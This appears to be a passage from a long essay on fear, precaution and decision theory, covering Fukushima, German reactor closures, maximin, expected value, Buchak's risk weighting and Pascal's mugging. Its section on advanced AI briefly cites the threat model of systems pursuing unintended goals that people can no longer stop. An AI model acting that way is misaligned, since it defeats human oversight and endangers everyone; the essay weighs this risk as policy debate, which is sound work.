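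The Fukushima accident also followed an ignored warning. In 2008 engineers at the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than six. Executives asked for further study and postponed new defences, and three years later a wave of roughly 14 metres hit the plant. A parliamentary commission called the accident "man-made". Japanese courts have since acquitted the executives, partly because they doubted that the forecast was reliable enough to require action. If the commission is right, the evacuation deaths resulted partly from too little fear of a tsunami, and not only from excessive fear after the accident.

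| Case | Danger and response | Estimated deaths | Method | Part played by fear or its absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American roads, 2001–02 | Feared hijackings; drove instead of flying | 1,595 (Gigerenzer); about 2,170 (Blalock and colleagues) | Deaths above the expected number | Probably the main cause, with airport delays |
| Fukushima evacuation | Feared radiation; left homes and hospitals | 1,232 in an early count; over 2,300 in a broader one | Case-by-case decisions by local authorities | Partial; the first orders were reasonable |
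| Japanese electricity, 2011–14 | Feared another accident; stopped all reactors | 1,280 in 21 cities (Neidell and colleagues) | Effect of prices on deaths in cold weather | Partial; inspections were justified |
| German phase-out | Feared a reactor accident; closed reactors | About 1,100 a year (Jarvis and colleagues); 5,800 in total (Pineda and colleagues); 24,000 (WePlanet) | Models of power plants and pollution | Strong effect on timing; energy policy kept coal in use |
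| HPV vaccine in Japan | Feared side effects; stopped recommending it | 5,000–5,700, mostly in future | Model of infection and cancer | Strong, prolonged by official caution |
| Asbestos | Early warnings; weak rules and late bans | About 34,000 victims of delay in the Netherlands | Comparison with a ban in 1965 | Partial; commercial interests mattered |
| Leaded petrol | Early warnings; sold worldwide for decades | Over 1.2 million a year | Extrapolation from lead levels and disease | Partial; fear faded once refineries were safer |
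| Fukushima sea wall | Tsunami forecast; postponed defences | The evacuation deaths above | Same count | Disputed; the forecast was uncertain |

On these figures, too little fear has killed far more people than too much. But the comparison uses famous cases, and leaded petrol dominates it. People all over the world breathed lead from exhausts for most of a century, while the HPV scare affected girls in one country for a few years. To learn which mistake is more common, researchers would need a fair sample of warnings, including those that turned out to be wrong.

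### Counting false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count those wrong warnings in the second volume of *Late Lessons*. They found 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They accepted a case only if a government had regulated something and later evidence showed that it was harmless. Most cases failed this test because the risk was real, the risk was still in dispute, or nobody had regulated anything. Only four remained: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

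Hansen and Tickner's analysis is a useful reply to anyone who recites a long list of foolish scares. It doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because its results depend on how cases got onto the list and how Hansen and Tickner classified them.

The list began with complaints, so a harmless product that disappeared without protest would not be on it. Researchers also have little reason to keep testing a substance that nobody can sell, so a mistaken ban can go undetected for decades, whereas a mistaken approval eventually makes people ill. Cases still in dispute do not count as false alarms, although some probably are. *Late Lessons* has a similar bias, because its editors chose most of its cases for the warnings that had been ignored. They said they had looked for false alarms to include in the first volume and found none that were robust enough.

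The definition is a bigger problem for judging fear. Hijackings, reactor accidents and radiation are all real dangers, so neither the extra road deaths nor the German closures would count as results of a false alarm. Yet people died because the response was more dangerous than what they feared. Sunstein's argument that precautions create risks of their own is about such cases. Counting true and false alarms can't address that argument, which depends on the size of the danger and the harm done by the response.

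### Disasters that did not happen

Even a fair sample of warnings would leave out the main benefit of fear, which is the disasters it prevents. Suppose a frightened country builds the steady-toll power plant instead of the rare-disaster one. After forty years, a historian can count the 200 people it killed. The rejected plant would almost certainly have killed nobody in that time, so the historian will probably conclude that fear caused 200 deaths and prevented none, even though both plants had the same expected death toll.

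The record would look almost the same if the fear had been clearly justified. If the yearly chance of disaster had been 1 in 1,000, rejecting the plant would have saved an expected 2,000 lives over forty years and lost 200. But there would still have been a 96% chance that the plant would have run for those forty years without an accident, so the right decision would probably have looked like a mistake that lost 200 lives.

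The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of similar height struck it. Onagawa survived largely because an engineer named Yanosuke Hirai, who knew of a great tsunami in 869, had insisted on building it almost 15 metres above the sea. Without the 2011 tsunami, the extra height would have gone untested and looked like a waste of money.

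Researchers can also estimate an averted harm when they understand its cause well. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers estimate from models that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year. Jarvis and his colleagues used the same kind of reasoning for German coal, but here it counts harm that fear helped prevent. The estimate is possible because scientists can measure how the chemicals affect ozone and how ultraviolet light affects skin. Nobody has comparable measurements for the chance that deterrence will fail and start a nuclear war.

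Deaths from fear can be invisible too. No one can name a German who died because of the reactor closures, and patients who die because a frightened regulator delayed a good drug usually don't know that it would have saved them. Counts of both kinds of harm are incomplete, but one missing entry could matter more for catastrophes. The harm from a precaution often builds up year by year, so a few decades of data give some idea of its size. A single catastrophe could kill more people than all the cases in the table together, and a record that happens not to include one wouldn't show this.

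Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to record it. Any history that people can read will therefore contain no extinction, whether the past danger was small or large. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, which gives some reason to think that natural hazards such as asteroids rarely threaten the whole species. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and the absence of a catastrophe in that time is compatible with quite a high yearly risk. At 1 in 200 a year, the chance of getting through eighty years safely would still be about two in three. Near misses provide better evidence. One night in 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

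## Should the worst case override the expected value?

Near misses are evidence that a nuclear war could start by accident, but nobody can turn them into a precise probability. Most catastrophes that have never happened pose the same difficulty, and people still have to decide whether to risk them. Many economists would estimate the probability as best they can and multiply it by the loss, as they would for any other danger. Jonas thought that a serious threat of disaster was reason enough not to take the risk, even when there are equally good grounds for hope.

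### Jonas's rule and his ban

Jonas's rule is to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He restricts it to disasters that people have good reason to think possible, and excludes "mere fearful fantasies". Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it works in tiny steps over long periods, whereas technology makes large changes quickly and leaves little time to correct them. A new technology also becomes harder to give up, because people who were free to refuse it at first may depend on it by the time the harm appears.

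Jonas also proposed a ban stricter than his rule about which forecast to act on. As Dinneen quotes it, nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole", whatever the odds. Jonas allowed that a statesman might stake everything to avert the greatest evil, but not to achieve an improvement, because people can live without the greatest good.

Commentators often treat Jonas as the founder of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before a serious harm is proven. Bertrand Guillaume thinks Jonas's position differs from the principle more than it appears to. Governments that apply the principle take provisional measures and revise them as the science improves, whereas Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain and did not treat the probability of the worst case as decisive.

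### Maximin and the flight to Chicago

Jonas's ban resembles maximin, decision theory's simpler rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 and may also cause a loss of 10,000, measured in the same unit. If the probability of the loss is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 and the expected net benefit is 0.9, so someone who follows expected value will accept the technology. Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of accepting (−9,999) with the worst outcome of refusing (0) and will refuse. They would also refuse if the probability were one in a billion, or if the benefit were 9,000.

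The economist John Harsanyi thought this indifference to probability was absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin the person must stay in New York, however safe the flight, and by the same reasoning nobody could cross a street.

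Harsanyi's traveller has a fair idea of the odds, but most defenders of maximin recommend it only when people have no idea of them. Sunstein (2024) discusses this kind of uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, and borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could produce a number for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

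Harsanyi would have replied that a person can always assign some probability, if only by treating each outcome as equally likely. Sunstein considers that assumption arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal. But nobody has shown that maximin is less arbitrary. It in effect gives all the weight to the worst outcome, and people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to do that either, so its defenders need a further argument.

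### Gardiner's conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, was reasonable only in special circumstances. These have three features, which support the rule best in combination: people have little or no idea of the probabilities, they care very little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could turn out in ways they can hardly accept.

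The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. In his example, which Sunstein quotes, you either receive $100 or are shot under option A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist under option B. Most people who didn't know the odds would choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people do not have to guard against every disaster someone can imagine.

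These conditions answer Harsanyi because his example does not meet them. The job in Chicago is much better than the one in New York, so the traveller cares about the gain. The conditions also exclude many real choices about technology. The rare-disaster plant fails the test because refusing it means building the steady-toll plant, which kills 200 people over forty years, and nobody could say that they care little about those lives.

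Regulators can also often decide without any rule about worst cases. Sunstein describes a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody needs to know where in that range the benefits lie, because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. He calls this breakeven analysis. It fails when the range includes both a large net gain and a catastrophe, which is the situation Jonas had in mind.

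### Sunstein's two positions

Sunstein is best known as an opponent of precaution. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he complains that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, the limit then in force on arsenic in American drinking water might, in the worst case, have allowed more than 100 deaths a year. But a stricter limit would make water more expensive, and some households might then switch to private wells with even more arsenic. A regulator who must avoid every possible harm therefore can't tighten the limit or leave it alone.

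He has also defended a narrower principle for catastrophic harms, which would require elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks when nobody can assign probabilities to them. He warns against using it where the precautions would be very costly or dangerous, eliminate large benefits, or create uncertain risks of their own. Defending the narrower principle is consistent with his first objection, which is to a principle that covers every possible harm. The narrower one leads to a clear choice as long as only one option threatens a catastrophe.

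The philosopher Neil Manson showed how easily someone can imagine a precaution causing a catastrophe of its own. In his example, which Rendall (2017) repeats in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, which could start a nuclear war. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, then we can neither cut emissions nor continue them, since continuing them could cause runaway warming.

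Gardiner requires threats to be realistic in order to exclude stories like Manson's, and nearly everyone who defends precaution has a similar requirement. But calling Manson's story unrealistic largely means that it is very unlikely. People who use maximin because they have no probabilities therefore still need at least a rough sense of probability to decide which threats count. With a threshold, a small difference in that rough sense can decide whether a threat determines policy or is ignored entirely.

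### When two models disagree

Expected value also depends on a judgement about which threats to take seriously, because someone has to estimate the probability. Suppose the figure of 1 in 100,000 in the example comes from one team's model, and a second team's equally credible model gives 1 in 100. The average of the two is about 1 in 200, so the expected loss is about 50, which is fifty times the benefit. Someone who follows expected value will now refuse the technology, as someone who follows maximin did from the start.

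The reassuring model barely affects this result. The technology breaks even when the probability of the loss is 1 in 10,000, and a weight of 0.9% on the alarming model is enough to raise the average probability to that level. Adding a third model in which the probability of loss is zero, and weighting all three equally, only reduces the expected loss to about 33.

Someone can think that a disaster is very unlikely, and that the people who fear it are probably wrong, and still have good reason to avoid the risk if the loss would be large enough. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to stop a technology can produce a model that predicts a huge loss, and the argument works even at very low credence in the model. Whether the model deserves even 1% credence depends on the evidence for it, such as an account of how the disaster would happen or a record of near misses.

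### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Two economists debated this problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) warned that the studies he had reviewed implied a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. He argued that this chance could outweigh all the likelier outcomes combined in a cost-benefit analysis.

Weitzman argued that the probability of extreme losses may fall too slowly, as the losses grow, for the expected loss to be finite. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the chances of the same losses were instead 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, and so on, the possibilities would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and the total would never much exceed 1.1. Statisticians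 say that the first pattern has a "fat tail". Weitzman thought that scientists with limited climate data cannot rule out such a tail. His argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", also assumes that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that several unlikely things would all have to happen: the climate would have to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, warming would have to do unusually severe damage, and governments and scientists would have to ignore the danger signs. He also thought the theorem had absurd implications. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that under the theorem the world should be willing to pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was spending perhaps $4 million a year on tracking asteroids.

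The low spending on asteroids proves little, since people may simply neglect dangers they have never seen. The $10 trillion figure is a better objection, because spending that much on such a small reduction in risk implies that what the asteroid would destroy is worth $10²⁴, or about ten billion years of the world's present output. Few people would accept that valuation once they saw it. If the loss were infinite, the theorem would give no guidance, because every policy has some tiny chance of disaster.

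Rendall, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, thinks Weitzman meant only that the loss was large enough for a small probability of it to dominate the decision, not that it was infinite. On that reading, probabilities still matter. Either cutting emissions or continuing them could lead to catastrophe, but continuing them is much more likely to do so.

Weitzman compared the choice to buying fire insurance when one adviser says a homeowner does not need it and another, equally credible, says it is essential. Weitzman thought it would be foolish to decide between them by tossing a coin. In Rendall's numerical version, the homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and the yearly risk of fire is 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that the second is right and the risk is 1 in 1,000. The policy costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 after a fire. On the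 first adviser's figure, the expected payment is $50 a year, so the policy is a bad buy. When the two risks are weighted by their probabilities, the expected payment is $230, so the homeowner should buy the policy despite thinking that the first adviser is probably right.

Nordhaus can accept this reasoning and still reject Weitzman's conclusion, because the homeowner knows from past fires that the advisers' estimate is about right, and no such record exists for twenty degrees of warming. Much of the dispute is about whether economists should include such extreme possibilities at all, and more data on ordinary warming will not settle that question.

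### Can expected value justify Jonas's rule?

Rendall argues in a workshop draft that expected value can justify Jonas's rule, although philosophers usually present Jonas as a critic of cost-benefit analysis. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, and the gains from most technologies are small beside it. People who act on a mistaken hopeful forecast therefore lose far more than people who act on a mistaken fearful one. Following Jonas's rule can thus be a good bet even if the hopeful forecast is more likely to be true.

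Rendall also defends Jonas's ban as a practical rule. People who calculate the expected value of each gamble separately may take some of them too lightly, so it can be better to rule them all out. Small risks also add up. If humanity accepted a 1% chance of extinction every century, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

To avoid paralysis, Rendall limits the ban to a few dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, whose cause is well understood and where there is good reason to think that acting is riskier than abstaining. This answers Manson's story but leaves out much of what Jonas wanted to protect. Jonas also forbade gambling with the "essence" of humanity and counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. An accident at the rare-disaster plant would be terrible but would not threaten the species, so Rendall's version of the ban would not cover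 it.

The justification also depends on how much the survival of humanity is worth. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Rendall thinks Compton was right to take this seriously even if the chance was only about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that chance amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. Someone who counted only those deaths might have accepted the risk to shorten a war that was killing far more people, but would probably have refused if they also counted all future generations. Jonas would have refused without counting anyone, unless he thought defeat was the kind of supreme evil that justifies staking everything. Expected value therefore supports his ban only for people who already give great weight to the future, and even for them a large enough benefit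 could outweigh the risk.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a position between expected value and maximin. She thinks that two people can agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and still reasonably make different choices, because they differ in how much they care about avoiding the worst. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, represents this attitude with a "risk function", r, and replaces expected value with risk-weighted expected utility:

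REU = Σᵢ r(Σⱼ≥ᵢ p(Eⱼ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

The outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on run from worst to best, u(xⱼ) is how much the person values outcome xⱼ, and p(Eⱼ) is the probability of the event that leads to xⱼ. The sum starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds the gain in value from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, for example p², so possible improvements count for less.

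Buchak illustrates this with a student who could study law, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or music, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected utility (1 against 0.99). But a cautious student with r(p) = p² would value law at 0.98 and music at only 0.1. Unlike someone who follows maximin, this student would still choose music if success in it were valuable or likely enough.

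In the technology example, when the probability of the loss is 1 in 100,000, r(p) = p² reduces the value from 0.9 to 0.8, so the cautious person still accepts the technology. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster, so this person refuses when the probability is above about 1 in 20,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. The difference matters more for the two power plants, which have equal expected deaths. The rare-disaster plant now counts as if it killed ten people a year instead of five, so the cautious person prefers the steady-toll plant without misjudging the odds.

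Refusing the technology at 1 in 100,000 would require a much more extreme attitude, such as r(p) = p²⁰, but that attitude would also give an even chance of something good a weight of about one in a million, which is hardly reasonable. Someone who instead gave the worst outcome a fixed extra weight of 1%, however unlikely it was, would refuse the technology but would also have to take Manson's story about emissions and nuclear war seriously. Buchak's theory allows caution about rare catastrophes, but it does not by itself show how much caution is right.

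For that, she adds a principle about choosing for others. If we do not know how people feel about risk, we should not take a risk for them unless every reasonable person would take it. Climate policy affects future people whose attitudes we cannot know, so she concludes that we should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster. The principle is plausible for a doctor with an unconscious patient. It is harder to apply to people who do not exist yet, because who is born depends on which policy we choose, so it is unclear whose attitudes the policy should respect.

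Buchak defended the same basis for precaution in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). She thinks caution about bad outcomes is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. One advantage is that caution about bad outcomes still applies once the odds are known. If ambiguity aversion were the only reason for precaution, that reason would disappear when engineers established that a plant had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

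### Following a rule without dread

A person who felt no dread could apply any of these rules if given the inputs. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes. Expected value requires a probability and a numerical value for each outcome, and Buchak's formula also requires a risk function.

Fear could still help people make the judgments that Gardiner's conditions require: that an outcome is unacceptable and that the gains hardly matter. Jonas would say that people learn this by imagining the loss. Someone who felt no dread would have to rely on what other people say they could not bear to lose, or on a general principle such as the value of human survival.

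Fear is a worse guide to whether a threat is realistic. Carroll's students judged a candidate more likely to win after imagining the victory, so a frightened person who dwells on Manson's nuclear war scenario may start to find it realistic. A judge that feels no dread has an advantage here, provided it can also recognise a real danger that nobody has seen before.

On Buchak's view, even a judge who feels no dread needs a reason to use expected value. The risk function r(p) = p, which gives bad outcomes no extra weight, is one attitude among many and needs a defence like any other. Her principle for choosing on behalf of others also makes the judge's own feelings irrelevant. A calm official should still be cautious about the rare-disaster plant if some reasonable residents would be, and a terrified official should be no more cautious than those residents.

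Jonas's ban is the simplest rule to understand, but people may find it the hardest to keep. It matters most when a technology offers great benefits and its danger seems remote, which is when people are most tempted to make an exception. Dread could help them resist, and a law with penalties could deter people who feel no dread, though someone has to care enough about the danger to pass it.

### Precaution towards advanced AI

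Sunstein mentions artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible case for worst-case reasoning, because some people believe that it could cause human extinction and that nobody can say how likely this is. Two of Gardiner's conditions seem to hold, since extinction is unacceptable and experts' estimates of its probability range from almost zero to almost certain. Researchers have also described how extinction might result from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop, although critics dispute how realistic this is. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains. Sunstein warns that precaution can prevent "miracles" as well as disasters, and a technology that cured most diseases would be such a miracle.

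Forgone gains are a weaker objection when the precaution only delays a technology. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* makes this argument about molecular nanotechnology. If the technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, whereas a mistake could be permanent. Expected value therefore already favours going slowly, and no special principle is necessary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do.

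Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligence don't need a rule about uncertain catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, almost any rule forbids building it, so the debate has to be about their evidence.

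The economist Charles Jones used expected utility to reach a more moderate conclusion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In most versions of his model, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of output every year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The result depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is not well known.

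Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction, has also made a case against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now living will die without some medical breakthrough, so he thinks even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. Maximin does little to help these people choose, since death is the worst outcome whether they wait or go ahead.

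About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more people alive today than it would let die if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. By this rough calculation, the case for delay depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. Counting the extra years each person might gain would strengthen Bostrom's case, but counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting far more. Jonas would reject the comparison with surgery because his ethics treats humanity as the patient, and humanity survives the deaths of its individual members.

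Other critics object that restrictions would create new dangers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and think that estimates of the chance of extinction are too poorly founded to guide policy. In their view, limiting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to those developers' mistakes. They prefer measures that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, because these would be useful whether or not the pessimists are right.

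Such measures are attractive because people can support them without agreeing about probabilities. But anyone who declines to estimate the probability of extinction must still decide how much weight to give it. If resilience would also protect people from a superintelligent system they could not control, there is little reason to restrict AI development as well. If it would not, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restrictions requires either great confidence that such a system will not be built or evidence that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely. In the earlier example, giving the alarming model a weight of only 1% made the technology a bad bet.

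## Does fear stop us from being ruled by tiny probabilities?

Expected value can count against a technology even when there is only a 1% chance that an alarming model of it is right. The same reasoning applies to far smaller chances, because a larger gain or loss can always make up for a lower probability. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving two trillion lives. The gamble has the higher expected value, at two lives, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Its expected value would be the same if the chance were one in a trillion trillion and the number of lives were two trillion trillion.

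Philosophers call this general view fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it roughly as the view that, for any certain good outcome and any probability, however small, some finite value is so large that the small probability of getting it is better than the certain outcome. Expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, as it does if every extra life saved is worth as much as the first. If losses have no limit either, a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse than any certain harm.

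Most people would probably refuse to give up something certain for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. If they refuse because they are afraid of losing what they have or of being cheated, emotion may protect them from a mistake that someone without fear would make. But fear can also make people let a tiny probability of disaster decide what they do. And some philosophers think fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is worth more than a certain modest one, is correct, so they would not consider taking the gamble a mistake.

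### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent even without proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the argument is that a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only something finite if God does not. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so believing is the better bet even if the chance that God exists is one in a billion.

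The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot pointed out that an imam could use the same argument for Islam, and anyone can invent more gods who offer infinite rewards. Some defenders of the wager answer that people should bet on the most probable god, and that invented gods have no tradition behind them. By that reasoning, people should choose between two religions based on even the slightest difference in probability.

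The problem also arises when the stakes are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Yudkowsky can write the number in a few symbols, although writing it out in full would take more material than the universe contains. A common way of assigning probabilities gives lower odds to claims that take longer to describe. By adding one symbol, the stranger can make the number vastly larger while lowering the odds only a little, so the expected number of deaths rises as the threatened number grows.

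The many-gods objection is less helpful here. The stranger might be just as likely to kill people if he gets the money, but the deaths would cancel out only if the two tiny probabilities were exactly equal. Otherwise, the difference between them would still dominate the decision.

Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with an offer instead of a threat. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

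A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. Its mugger wants a pint of beer, and relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect the future of humanity. People also use the label "Pascal's mugging" too freely, and the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* objects to applying it to every high-stakes argument regardless of probability. For example, a reactor accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is about a trillion times more likely than the event Pascal bet on.

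### Fifty thousand good trades

Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how difficult this is in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

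Every swap looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. After 693 swaps, the ticket has about an even chance of working. After about 6,900, the chance is 1 in 1,000. After 50,000, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

Someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They call someone who refuses one of the swaps timid, meaning that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One could then say that every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.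 The usual objection is that someone with these preferences might pay for each swap and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity, though it may look like the mildest choice because it only requires saying no once. They imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might say that no machine with only a 9.9% chance of saving anyone is better. Now suppose engineers alter the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. That is surely an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or nobody if it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone is now 9.9%. A person who accepted each improvement has to prefer this machine to the original, which contradicts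 the timid view.

One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism relies on uncertainty about events that nobody can change. Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving a vast number, and is very unsure how much good the past contained. If this uncertainty is wide enough, saving one life hardly affects the chance that the world's total value, past and future, will reach any given level, and the gamble can affect that chance more. With uncertainty of the right shape, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level, so preferring the certain life would be perverse.

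Suppose historians could discover exactly how good the past was. Whatever they found, a person who rejects fanaticism would go back to thinking the gamble was no better than the certain life. That person would therefore have to prefer the gamble today while knowing that any finding would change their mind. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection, after the study of ancient India, where much remains to be discovered.

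This inconsistency is serious, but it arises only if the person is enormously uncertain. For a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, they would have to be unsure about the past on a scale of roughly 10 quadrillion lives, and no ancient civilisation could have had that many people. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough, at least for chances of one in a billion or more.

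Fanaticism leads to strange results too. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine distant descendants who could build an excellent utopia but are not quite certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for that payoff, and keep looking even as they grew more certain that they would find nothing.

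The St Petersburg gamble raises a different problem. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but every actual prize is finite. A fanatic who follows expected value would therefore swap any prize for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who reject expected value face a similar problem, and find none of the responses to the paradox comfortable.

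### The ways out

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If no amount of happy life could be worth more than a million happy days, Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, which is too little to justify handing over his wallet. Caution about bad outcomes is not enough on its own, because the mugger can promise as many happy days as he likes. With Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², he would just have to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of 10¹⁶.

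A limit on value makes people timid. It can also make the value of helping people depend on places the helpers cannot influence, because if distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives, helping the poor here adds almost nothing.

A limit on how bad things can get is harder still to accept. If a billion deaths already come very close to the limit, a person with this view would prefer a 10% chance of eight billion deaths to a 10.1% chance of one billion. This would be a poor rule for decisions about catastrophes.

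Even someone who thinks value is probably limited may not escape fanaticism. Many philosophers think people should treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty, and maximise expected utility across the theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who does this, and gives even a tiny credence to a theory on which value is unlimited, ends up with fanatical preferences. A person can avoid this by acting only on the theory they think most likely, but then they treat a 51% credence the same as certainty.

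Another way to avoid being ruled by tiny probabilities is to ignore them, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a version of this idea. He argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero should allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold would need its own margin of error, and so would the next threshold, until people could ignore everything.

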